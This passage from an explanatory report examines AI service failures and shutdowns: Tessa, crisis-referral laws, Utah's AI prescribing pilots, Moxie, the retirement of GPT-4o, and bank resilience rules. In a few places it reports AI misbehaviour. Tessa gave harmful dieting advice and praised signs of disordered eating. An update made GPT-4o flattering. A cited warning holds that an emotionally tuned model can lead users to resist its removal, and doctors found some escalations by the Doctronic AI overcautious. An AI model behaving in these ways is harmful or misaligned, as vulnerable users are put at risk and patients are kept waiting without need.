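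In return for their obligations, market makers earn the difference between their buying and selling prices, often pay lower fees, and can end the agreement if it no longer suits them. Companies might object that they receive no such reward for keeping an agent available to the public. This objection is weak for a refund desk, because the customer has already paid the shop. It is stronger for a free service, such as a museum's chatbot that answers questions about the paintings. If the museum had to guarantee availability, it might sensibly remove the chatbot, and visitors would be slightly worse off.

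The duty to people who never dealt with the deployer needs a different basis. The patient whose ambulance was stuck behind a Waymo car had no agreement with the company, and no fee rebate could make the arrangement fair to them. The EU's shutdown rule is a better comparison for such cases, because it applies on the basis that a trader that stops badly can harm the whole market, including people it has never traded with.

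## Escalation in health care and mental health crises

A trading firm that can't trade safely is usually right to stop, but in health care stopping can harm people too. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, closed its human helpline. On 30 May it also disabled Tessa, the chatbot it had been promoting.

### The helpline and Tessa

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, with a handful of paid staff and between 90 and 165 volunteers. Nearly 70,000 people used it in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, many came from people who were suicidal, and replies to messages could take six to 11 days. NEDA also told volunteers that it now had a legal duty to report problems such as child abuse, which raised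 its insurance premiums. It announced the layoffs four days after the staff told it they had unionized, but denied any connection.

Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, called waits of a week or more "frankly unacceptable". Her criticism was fair, but the helpline still answered 54% of first contacts immediately, and closing it ended that help too.

A team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft designed Tessa as a weeks-long course on body image that could give only prewritten replies. In a small study, college students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference lasted at least six months. The study is decent evidence for the course, but not for using Tessa in place of a helpline.

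The software had also changed since the study. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that let the chatbot generate new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass considered the change part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA said nobody had told it. Either way, NEDA was relying on test results from an earlier version of the software.

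In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. That advice can reinforce an eating disorder, though many people could follow it safely. NEDA disabled Tessa within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Seven months earlier, the director of another charity had warned NEDA by sending it screenshots of Tessa discouraging her from eating "unhealthy" snacks. Cass removed that text, but nobody seems to have checked what else Tessa might tell people.

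NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the way NEDA shared the news might have led people to confuse two separate decisions, and that NEDA hadn't meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Her March email had announced both decisions together, as a "pivot" to AI. By June, NEDA offered people seeking help a screening tool and a map of other resources, but no one to talk to.

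NEDA removed its fallback before testing the replacement. It could have kept the helpline open while Tessa answered some real contacts under supervision, and then decided whether to close it. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, suggested keeping both permanently, with a chatbot to screen people around the clock and a human helpline beside it. NEDA replied that its volunteers had no crisis training and that people in danger should call 988, the national suicide and crisis line. That is a good reason to send emergencies to 988, but not to close the helpline to everyone else.

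### Referral and handoff in state law

Telling someone to call 988 is a referral rather than a handoff, because the user still has to make the call, possibly wait, and explain everything again. In a crisis, even small obstacles may be too much.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators may not run such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and they must publish details of the protocol. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

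Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters as a result.

The law doesn't define self-harm, so an operator has to decide whether a user who plans to stop eating should see the notice. It also exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so if the customer with the broken coffee grinder tells the shop's refund agent that she wants to die, the law doesn't require the agent to do anything. A refund agent will rarely receive such a message, but the shop should still have it show a hotline number, since this costs almost nothing.

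Other states have also passed chatbot laws. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes an Oregon law, effective January 2027, that requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a referral. The law also gives users a right to sue similar to California's. A Washington law that takes effect at the same time includes safety protocols for minors. Nebraska and Idaho have passed conversational AI laws that take effect in July 2027. According to Orrick, protocols under these laws typically involve a hotline referral or escalation to a human moderator, so an operator can often comply without a person taking over.

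Some states instead keep chatbots out of this role. Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that Nevada prohibits AI that provides professional mental health care or claims to, and that Illinois bars chatbots from therapeutic conversations with patients. These bans would prevent some bad advice, but many people with eating disorders may have no alternative to a chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft built Tessa because only about 20% of them get formal help.

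There is a case for stopping at a referral, because a trained counsellor at 988 is a better person to talk to than a companion app's moderator, who may have no more crisis training than NEDA's volunteers. But an operator can get closer to a handoff without employing counsellors. The chatbot could offer to connect the user directly, pass on a short summary if the user agrees, and stay in the conversation until a counsellor replies. The crisis line would need enough staff for this, and an app with millions of users should help pay for them. Otherwise the app depends on a public service much as Waymo depended on San Francisco's firefighters.

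### Missed crises and false alarms

Both a referral and a handoff depend on the chatbot detecting the crisis, which the original Tessa often failed to do. WHYY recounts that Tessa asked one user to set a small healthy eating goal, the user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them. Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and their bones were visible, and Tessa praised them for recognising a moment of confidence. Its developers published these failures and fixed some of them.

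Tessa's prewritten replies are a weak guide to how today's language models behave. Most of these models would probably recognise "Don't eat" as a warning sign. Suicide risk is harder to recognise when someone only hints at it, or reveals it gradually over weeks of conversation.

From July 2027, California's law requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Nobody can tell from that count how many of the referred users were in danger, how many crises the chatbot missed, or how many users contacted the hotline. The number who contacted the hotline matters most for choosing between a referral and a handoff. Crisis lines could help measure it by asking callers where they got the hotline's number and publishing the totals.

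Even a good crisis detector raises mostly false alarms, because few conversations involve a crisis. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that an app has a million conversations a week and 1,000 of them involve a suicidal crisis. Its detector catches 90% of the crises, missing 100, and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It therefore raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

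False alarms hardly matter for a referral, since showing a phone number 10,890 times costs the app almost nothing. If a counsellor spent 20 minutes on each alarm, the app would need about 97 full-time counsellors. The chatbot could reduce this workload by first asking users directly whether they are thinking about suicide and want to talk to someone. If that step removed 90% of the false alarms and missed 5% of the real ones, 1,854 conversations would remain, enough work for about 17 counsellors. The 45 people in crisis missed at this step would still have seen the phone number.

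The missed crises are hard to count. In this example, the 100 missed cases are among 989,110 conversations that raised no alarm, so clinicians would have to read nearly 10,000 strangers' private conversations, on average, to find one. Test conversations written by clinicians are cheaper and don't invade anyone's privacy, but they may not resemble real ones.

When a life is at stake, the threshold for handing over should be very low. But a false alarm will irritate someone who is writing a crime novel or grieving for a friend, and someone who sees the notice every week may stop reading it. California's law encourages needless notices, since an operator risks $1,000 for leaving one out but faces no penalty for showing one unnecessarily.

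A more serious danger is that people stop talking. NEDA's volunteers heard from an 11-year-old girl in Greece who was terrified of telling her parents about her eating disorder. If she had expected the helpline to tell them, she might never have written. Alerting the parents of another 11-year-old, who was suicidal, would have done little for her, because she had already told them and they had answered that they didn't believe in eating disorders.

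A chatbot should show a crisis hotline number even on slight evidence of risk, but it should normally ask before bringing in a person or passing on what the user has said. An exception makes sense when someone describes an immediate plan to kill themselves. The operator should explain this exception in advance. Some users will then hold back, but a user who learns of it only when a stranger joins the chat is unlikely to trust the service again.

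### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, escalation usually hands the decision to a doctor. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain state rules while a company tests a product. In late 2025 it let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne.

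Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out how the AI renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a prescription database for a more recent version, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy.

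It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

Nolla's patients upload photos of their faces and check in weekly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. Both companies reduce the doctors' role in stages:

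| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews decisions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 or so, daily |
| Doctor reviews only a sample | 5–10%, monthly | Weekly |
| Outside the AI's remit | New drugs, changed treatment, controlled substances | Oral drugs, severe acne, patients under 18 |
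| Case goes to a clinician | Newer prescription found, conflicting information, possible complications, or a request by the patient or pharmacist | No improvement, or a drug that isn't topical |

Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told the broadcaster KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients after the first 100 (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*), though some accounts say it ends with the 500th patient.

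The stages are sensible, but the samples are small. If doctors find no serious error in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 3% for Nolla's first 100 patients and 1.2% for Doctronic's first 250. A 3% rate of badly chosen acne creams might be tolerable, particularly with weekly check-ins, but a 1.2% rate of serious errors with blood thinners would not be.

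Doctronic's patients are also spread over many more treatments. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, there are on average 1.3 patients per drug. A few common drugs will account for most requests, so the AI may start renewing some of the others unaided before a doctor has checked a single case involving them. It would be better to count cases for each group of drugs and keep requiring a doctor's approval for any group with too few. The agreement lists what the company must measure in each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score it has to reach before moving on.

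Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agreement rate was 97% under a lenient count that required only the first doctor or a second one to agree. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds overly cautious.

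Out of 100 requests, that is roughly two renewals that neither doctor supported and up to nine needless escalations. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but it could easily raise the number of doubtful renewals from two to three or four. The doctors who reviewed the cases work for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

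In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused the next day, pointing out that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

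That was a fair answer for the first stage, but it doesn't address the later stages, where the board's objection is strongest. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and ten are wrong. A 5% sample misses all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a 10% sample misses them about 35% of the time. A fault could go on for several months before a doctor saw an example. The company could improve the sample by always including cases involving new drugs, older patients and people who take many medicines.

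The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, which suggests a cautious rollout. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Federal law is a separate uncertainty. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

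### When the system or the doctor is unavailable

Doctronic must maintain "reasonable server and storage capacity to enable continuous availability of data systems". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the same of Nolla and bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The liability clause protects a patient who gets the wrong cream better than one who gets no answer, because a system that is down produces no output.

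The capacity clause covers computers but not doctors. Doctronic's agreement promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases without defining "immediate" in minutes or hours. It also sets no deadline for other escalated cases and has no plan for an outage. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises licensed physicians around the clock, and Fadul told KSL the same about Nolla, but "available" could mean a wait of two minutes or two days. Doctronic must report the time from a request to the prescription's arrival at the pharmacy, but only from the third stage. It should report the wait for a doctor separately, since hundreds of quick automatic renewals could hide a few long waits.

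A few days' delay in refilling an acne medication does little harm, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner faces a higher risk of a stroke. The AI could ask every patient how many doses are left and use the answer to set the doctor's deadline. A doctor might have three days to respond to a patient with two weeks of pills, but only three hours if the patient has one pill left. If the doctor misses the deadline, or the system goes down before the request is finished, the company should tell the patient and the pharmacy at once so that they can try another doctor.

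The agreement handles failures to match a patient to a prescription particularly badly. If the AI can't make the match, perhaps because the label is torn, it tells the patient it can't help and gives her a technical support email address. A pharmacist could probably resolve the problem in minutes, and the process already gives pharmacists a direct line to Doctronic's doctors.

Unlike NEDA's callers, who lost the old service, these patients can still ask their own doctor to renew a prescription. This fallback is weak in much of Utah, where all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. It will get weaker if the pilots succeed and clinics move the staff who handle renewals to other work. Before making either service permanent, the state should check how quickly local clinics could take the patients back.

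## When an AI service is shut down for good

Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied. When Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, families who owned a Moxie had no fallback, unlike patients in Utah's prescribing pilots.

### Three endings

Embodied, which made AI robots for children, expected all of them to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children, but no support staff, repairs or refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to prioritize refunds for robots bought in the previous 30 days. Parents who had bought on credit had to take up the remaining payments with the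 lender. The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice, so it described its few days' warning as a courtesy.

Embodied also told owners that nobody could replicate its cloud services at home, which proved too pessimistic. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reported that by 20 December the company was planning OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on their own computers. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* later announced that the program was ready and that the company's servers would close by 30 January, about seven weeks after the first announcement. Owners had to install a final update before then, so a family that missed the message could lose the robot for good. Embodied gave no warranty and referred people with questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. OpenMoxie could keep a robot working,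 but parents had to run the service themselves.

Soulmate, an app for creating AI companions, closed in 2023. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes a user called Mike who had created a companion named Anne and felt he was "losing the love of my life". Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorically or literally. Many planned for the end with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform. Advance warning was useful because users had to save the persona before the app closed.

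OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was different because the company was thriving and ChatGPT kept running. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ordinary users got no transition period. After a day of protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return for subscribers. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

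On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. But ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

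### How people react to losing a companion

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the protests over GPT-4o's removal by analysing 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical tasks such as work. One person who had used it as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, but the study can only show that complaints about lost choice and appeals to rights appeared together.

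Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, using a smaller OpenAI model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of the intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives, so recommending a replacement would not have satisfied most of these users.

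How final the loss seems may affect how people cope. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI companions, used a language model to find those about endings, and analysed about 800 by hand. Users who thought they could get their companion back tended to try one fix after another, while those who thought the loss was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. One user, who kept loading old conversations into new chats, described a "cyclical sequence of pain".

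If this is right, OpenAI's decision to bring the model back in August 2025 may have made its eventual loss harder. Altman said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model, which gave users a reason to keep hoping and campaigning. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement six months later. Announcing a fixed end date when the model returned might have been kinder.

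None of these studies can show how common serious distress was. The posts came from people who chose to write in public. Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each and represent about one in 110,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. People may exaggerate their grief for an audience, or hide it because they are embarrassed. The researchers had no clinical measurements from before the change and no comparison group. A provider could get much better evidence by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups at different times and asking volunteers in each group about their wellbeing before and after.

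### What providers promise

Business customers who build on a model usually get more warning than people who use a chatbot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models in its API, three months for specialised ones and perhaps only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. For ChatGPT, the periods have varied widely:

| Model and service | Notice date | Last day or shutdown | Notice |
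|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (first withdrawal) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (final) | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
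| Claude Opus 4.5 in the API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

The dates for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Even within ChatGPT, organisations kept access longer than individual users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks. They may well have needed the extra time, but the person who lost a creative partner overnight needed it too.

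OpenAI seems to have given API users of GPT-4o half the shutdown notice that its policy promises for a generally available model, and it gave no safety reason alongside the dates. In October, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* guaranteed at least six months' notice before most models were retired. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days, although Anthropic also gives most new models a date, usually a year after launch, before which it doesn't expect to retire them. Sixty days is enough for a well-prepared shop that uses an agent for refunds to test a replacement, but the timing can be awkward. If the agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5, the shop has to replace the model during the Christmas returns season.

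Getting data out is easier than keeping a model. OpenAI left users' old conversations in place and continued them on newer models. By contrast, Fortune's *The downfall of AI startup Humane* reported on 20 February 2025 that Humane's wearable AI device, the AI Pin, would stop working at the end of the month and that customers should download their photos, videos and notes before the company deleted them on the 28th. EU law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. But many Soulmate and GPT-4o users found that a transcript doesn't make another model answer in the same way.

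Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't promise the same for other models.

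### Reasons to let companies withdraw a service

A company must be able to remove something dangerous quickly. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within days. If OpenAI had given ninety days' notice first, users would have been exposed to the flattery throughout that period. NEDA was also right to disable its chatbot Tessa quickly.

Cost is another good reason to shut down old models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A company that had to run every old model indefinitely would probably release fewer new ones or charge more for them.

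Keeping a service open can also prolong an unhealthy attachment. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions may lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The warning is fair, but protests alone can't show whether an attachment is unhealthy, because people also protest when they lose something good. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider some endings essential and quote a married father who deleted a role-playing app because he was spending more and more time in its imaginary world. He felt empty afterwards, but he had chosen when to delete it.

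These arguments support the freedom to end a service, but only danger justifies ending it without warning. OpenAI didn't cite danger when it retired GPT-4o, and by then it had offered the model to subscribers for another six months. Even when a company has to switch off a dangerous agent immediately, it can explain why, let people download their records and keep staff available to answer questions.

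### When the company no longer exists

Promises to give notice or preserve model weights are of little use if nobody is left to carry them out. Anthropic's promise to keep its models, for example, lasts only as long as the company does.

Insolvency law varies by country, but it generally turns a company's promises into claims for money. If the refund shop fails while it owes 2,000 customers €140 each, they are normally paid only after the shop's secured lenders and the costs of the insolvency. If enough is left to pay them five cents per euro owed, the customer with the coffee grinder gets €7. The person winding up the company can usually abandon promises to repair something or call someone back, which leaves the customer with another claim for money. A right to reach a human is worth even less, because a missed conversation has no obvious monetary value.

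Duties to protect personal data last longer because they bind whoever holds the data. Embodied promised to delete children's data securely when it dissolved, but warned that a buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it under the buyer's own privacy policy. Someone would still have to carry out the deletion, and Embodied had already told customers that it would have no support staff.

### Arrangements made in advance

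A company has to put useful shutdown arrangements in place while it is financially healthy, because it will have few options once it runs out of money.

*A wind-down fund* would have helped Moxie's owners most. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 robots, each of which costs $3 a month to run. Three more months of service would cost $90,000, and a small support team might cost another $45,000. That comes to $13.50 per robot, less than 2% of Moxie's $799 price. The company could set the money aside with each sale, but an independent trustee has to hold it, because creditors could otherwise claim it. This would tie up scarce capital, and start-ups will object to that, but a company that can't set aside this much probably shouldn't be selling children a companion that depends on its servers.

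*Escrow* means that a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it under agreed conditions. For an AI agent, the copy needs to include the code, instructions, company policies and connections to other systems. The deployer usually can't deposit the provider's model, so the agent must also work with another model. Someone should rebuild the service from the deposited copy once a year to check that it works. Insolvency law often blocks clauses triggered by insolvency, so it is safer to release the software when the service has been down for, say, seven days.

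*Open release* costs the company little and can keep a product working for years, as OpenMoxie may do for some families. It suits people who have technical skills or a friend with them. A children's robot on a home network needs security updates, which may come only from volunteers after an open release. Open release would be a mistake for a service that closed because it was harmful, such as Tessa. A companion app could help its users without releasing its full code by letting each of them export the companion's description, memories and conversations in a format that other apps can read. Most of the Soulmate users in Banks' study tried to do something like this by hand.

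*Transferring open promises to another firm* is the only one of these arrangements that could get the customer with the coffee grinder her money. The shop could hand over its list of promises, but no firm will take on €280,000 of refunds without the money to pay them. The shop would therefore need a guarantee from a bank or insurer that covers the refunds and the cost of processing them. Package holiday organisers in the EU must already have similar security to refund travellers and bring them home if the organiser becomes insolvent. A guarantee for every small promise would cost more than it is worth, so it makes sense to start with money that customers have already paid and services they can't safely lose overnight.

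## Bank rules on how long a service may be down

If the shop that sold the coffee grinder has gone bankrupt, the customer may still get her money back by asking her bank to reverse the card payment. Banks also increasingly use AI to handle such requests. Unlike shops, banks in the UK must decide in advance how long an important service may be down and be able to stay within that limit.

### Impact tolerances

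The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* describes three steps. A firm first identifies its important business services, looking at harm beyond its own commercial interests. It then sets the most disruption each service may suffer, which regulators call an impact tolerance. Finally, it makes sure it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

Two regulators apply the rules to banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees banks' financial soundness. The FCA defines the limit as the point at which further disruption could cause "intolerable harm", which is worse than inconvenience and hard for a customer to recover from. The limit must include a length of time, but a bank can add other measures, such as the number of failed payments. Firms had to set their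 limits by March 2022 and had until 31 March 2025 to show they could stay within them.

A tolerance applies to the service, whatever technology delivers it. If a bank's payment-dispute agent is down for a week but staff keep settling disputes on time, the bank stays within its tolerance. The service is arguably disrupted if the agent wrongly rejects valid claims, even though every server is working.

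### An hour, a day and a week without the dispute agent

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 disputes a day (the figures are invented). In the first hour of an outage, most of the about 80 people who contact it lose only time. But someone watching a thief spend her money needs to block her card within minutes, so the block button and the emergency phone line have to work without the agent. UK payment law already requires banks to let customers report a stolen card at any time. If a bank doesn't, the customer normally doesn't have to pay for what the thief spends.

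After a day, some people can't pay for rent or food because a thief has taken the money. Suppose 300 of the day's disputes are this urgent, and the bank has trained 25 employees from other departments who can each settle 20 disputes a day. They can settle all 300 and another 200 if the bank can tell which cases are urgent. The bank could sort many of the disputes by asking customers on a form whether they have enough money for the coming week.

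After a week, the staff have settled 3,500 disputes and 10,500 people are still waiting. Some may miss the card network's deadline for reversing a payment, and the bank can't extend that deadline by itself. The form should therefore ask for the payment date, so that staff can handle the claims closest to the deadline first. The shops that received the disputed payments are also waiting to learn whether they can keep the money.

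The bank might set these tolerances:

| Part of the service | Longest disruption | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card | 15 minutes | App button and phone line that don't use the model |
| Refunding urgent losses | 24 hours | Form and 25 trained employees |
| Settling other disputes | 5 days | A second model, with staff checking a sample |

Staff alone couldn't meet the last limit, because the backlog grows by 1,500 cases a day. The bank would need a second model that it has already tested on disputes.

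It then has to choose its scenarios. A repeat of OpenAI's seven-hour outage of July 2026 is plausible. In a more severe scenario, the provider could withdraw the model for a week after finding a security flaw. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, the Bank of England's financial stability committee has considered a similar case, in which a precautionary shutdown of a shared service disrupts several firms at once.

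### What an average hides

A service level objective based on total uptime can treat many short interruptions the same as one long outage. Suppose one bank's dispute service has a ten-minute interruption on 60 days in a quarter, and another's has a single outage of ten hours. Both services were up about 99.5% of the time and would meet a 99.5% objective. Only the second bank, whose customers could have gone a whole working day without help, would breach a four-hour tolerance.

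The tolerance, by contrast, limits how long each outage lasts but not how often outages happen. A service that fails for three hours every day never breaches a four-hour limit, although it is up only 87.5% of the time. A bank therefore needs both a tolerance and a measure of the percentage of time the service is up.

If a service degrades unnoticed, someone also has to decide when to start counting the downtime. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 affected answers for weeks before the company understood it. A bank that counted only from discovery could have a month of wrong refusals and still stay within a two-day tolerance. It should count from the first wrong refusal, even if it can only work out the date later.

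### Outages and compensation at UK banks

The best public figures on UK bank outages come from the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises UK financial policy. Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems crashed for over 800 hours in last two years* reports that nine large banks and building societies had at least 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025. The failures lasted 803 hours in total, an average of about 89 hours per bank. Even if every failure had taken down a whole bank, average availability would still have been 99.5%.

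That total leaves out a three-day outage at Barclays that began on 31 January 2025, a payday for many people. Finextra's *UK banks hit a month of outages in the last two years* reports that 56% of online payments failed because of "severe degradation" of the bank's mainframe. Barclays expected to pay customers £5 million to £7.5 million for inconvenience or distress, which could bring its compensation for two years of outages to £12.5 million.

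Other banks paid far less than Barclays. The BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* lists £350,000 for Bank of Ireland, £232,697 for HSBC and £590 for AIB. Barclays had the most incidents, but its 33 were only about a fifth of the total, so the number of failures explains little of the gap. The severity of the outages and each bank's willingness to pay probably matter more. The tolerance rules don't set compensation.

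Payment Expert (2025) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, blamed branch closures for making outages more painful. Closing branches removed a fallback for customers whose app fails, much as cutting call centre staff does.

All these figures predate the March 2025 deadline, so they can't show whether the rules work. IBTimes UK's *A Terrifying Experience* mentions research suggesting that failures are accelerating into 2026, but a count of failures doesn't show how many lasted longer than a bank's tolerance. Regulators should have that number, because they expect a firm to notify them when it exceeds its tolerance, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*. They could publish the yearly number of breaches without naming any bank.

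Regulators' more recent warnings are mostly about what banks depend on. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) judged that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly, and that dependence on common suppliers could make disruption worse. It cited more capable AI agents and recent incidents that showed how hard such agents are to control.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

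The EU relies less on a single time limit and sets more rules for how firms prepare for outages. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms, crypto companies and others since 17 January 2025.

Most firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The most significant firms must also let testers mount a realistic attack on their live systems, normally every three years.

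A firm must report a major incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, then send an update and a final report. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the firm must also tell them without undue delay and explain what it is doing about it. Someone whose refund depends on a bank's agent is therefore more likely to hear about a failure than the refund shop's customer is. But the duty applies only if the firm notices the incident and classifies it as major, so a slow rise in wrong refusals could easily go unreported.

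DORA also requires an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The firm must test the plan and consider a decline in the supplier's quality as well as outright failure. For a dispute agent, that would mean rehearsing the move to another model before the provider announces it is retiring the current one. A bank that had not prepared would struggle to choose a replacement, test it and negotiate a contract within a 60-day notice period.

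Third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual incident report under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The share is higher in France, where the central bank's first deputy governor, Denis Beau, said that 60% of major incidents had a direct or indirect link to outside suppliers (První zprávy, *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*, 2026). Counting indirect links may explain part of the difference.

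### Who oversees the AI providers

A bank can't inspect a large supplier's network very thoroughly by itself, so both the EU and the UK let financial regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. By late 2026, neither had put a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic on its list:

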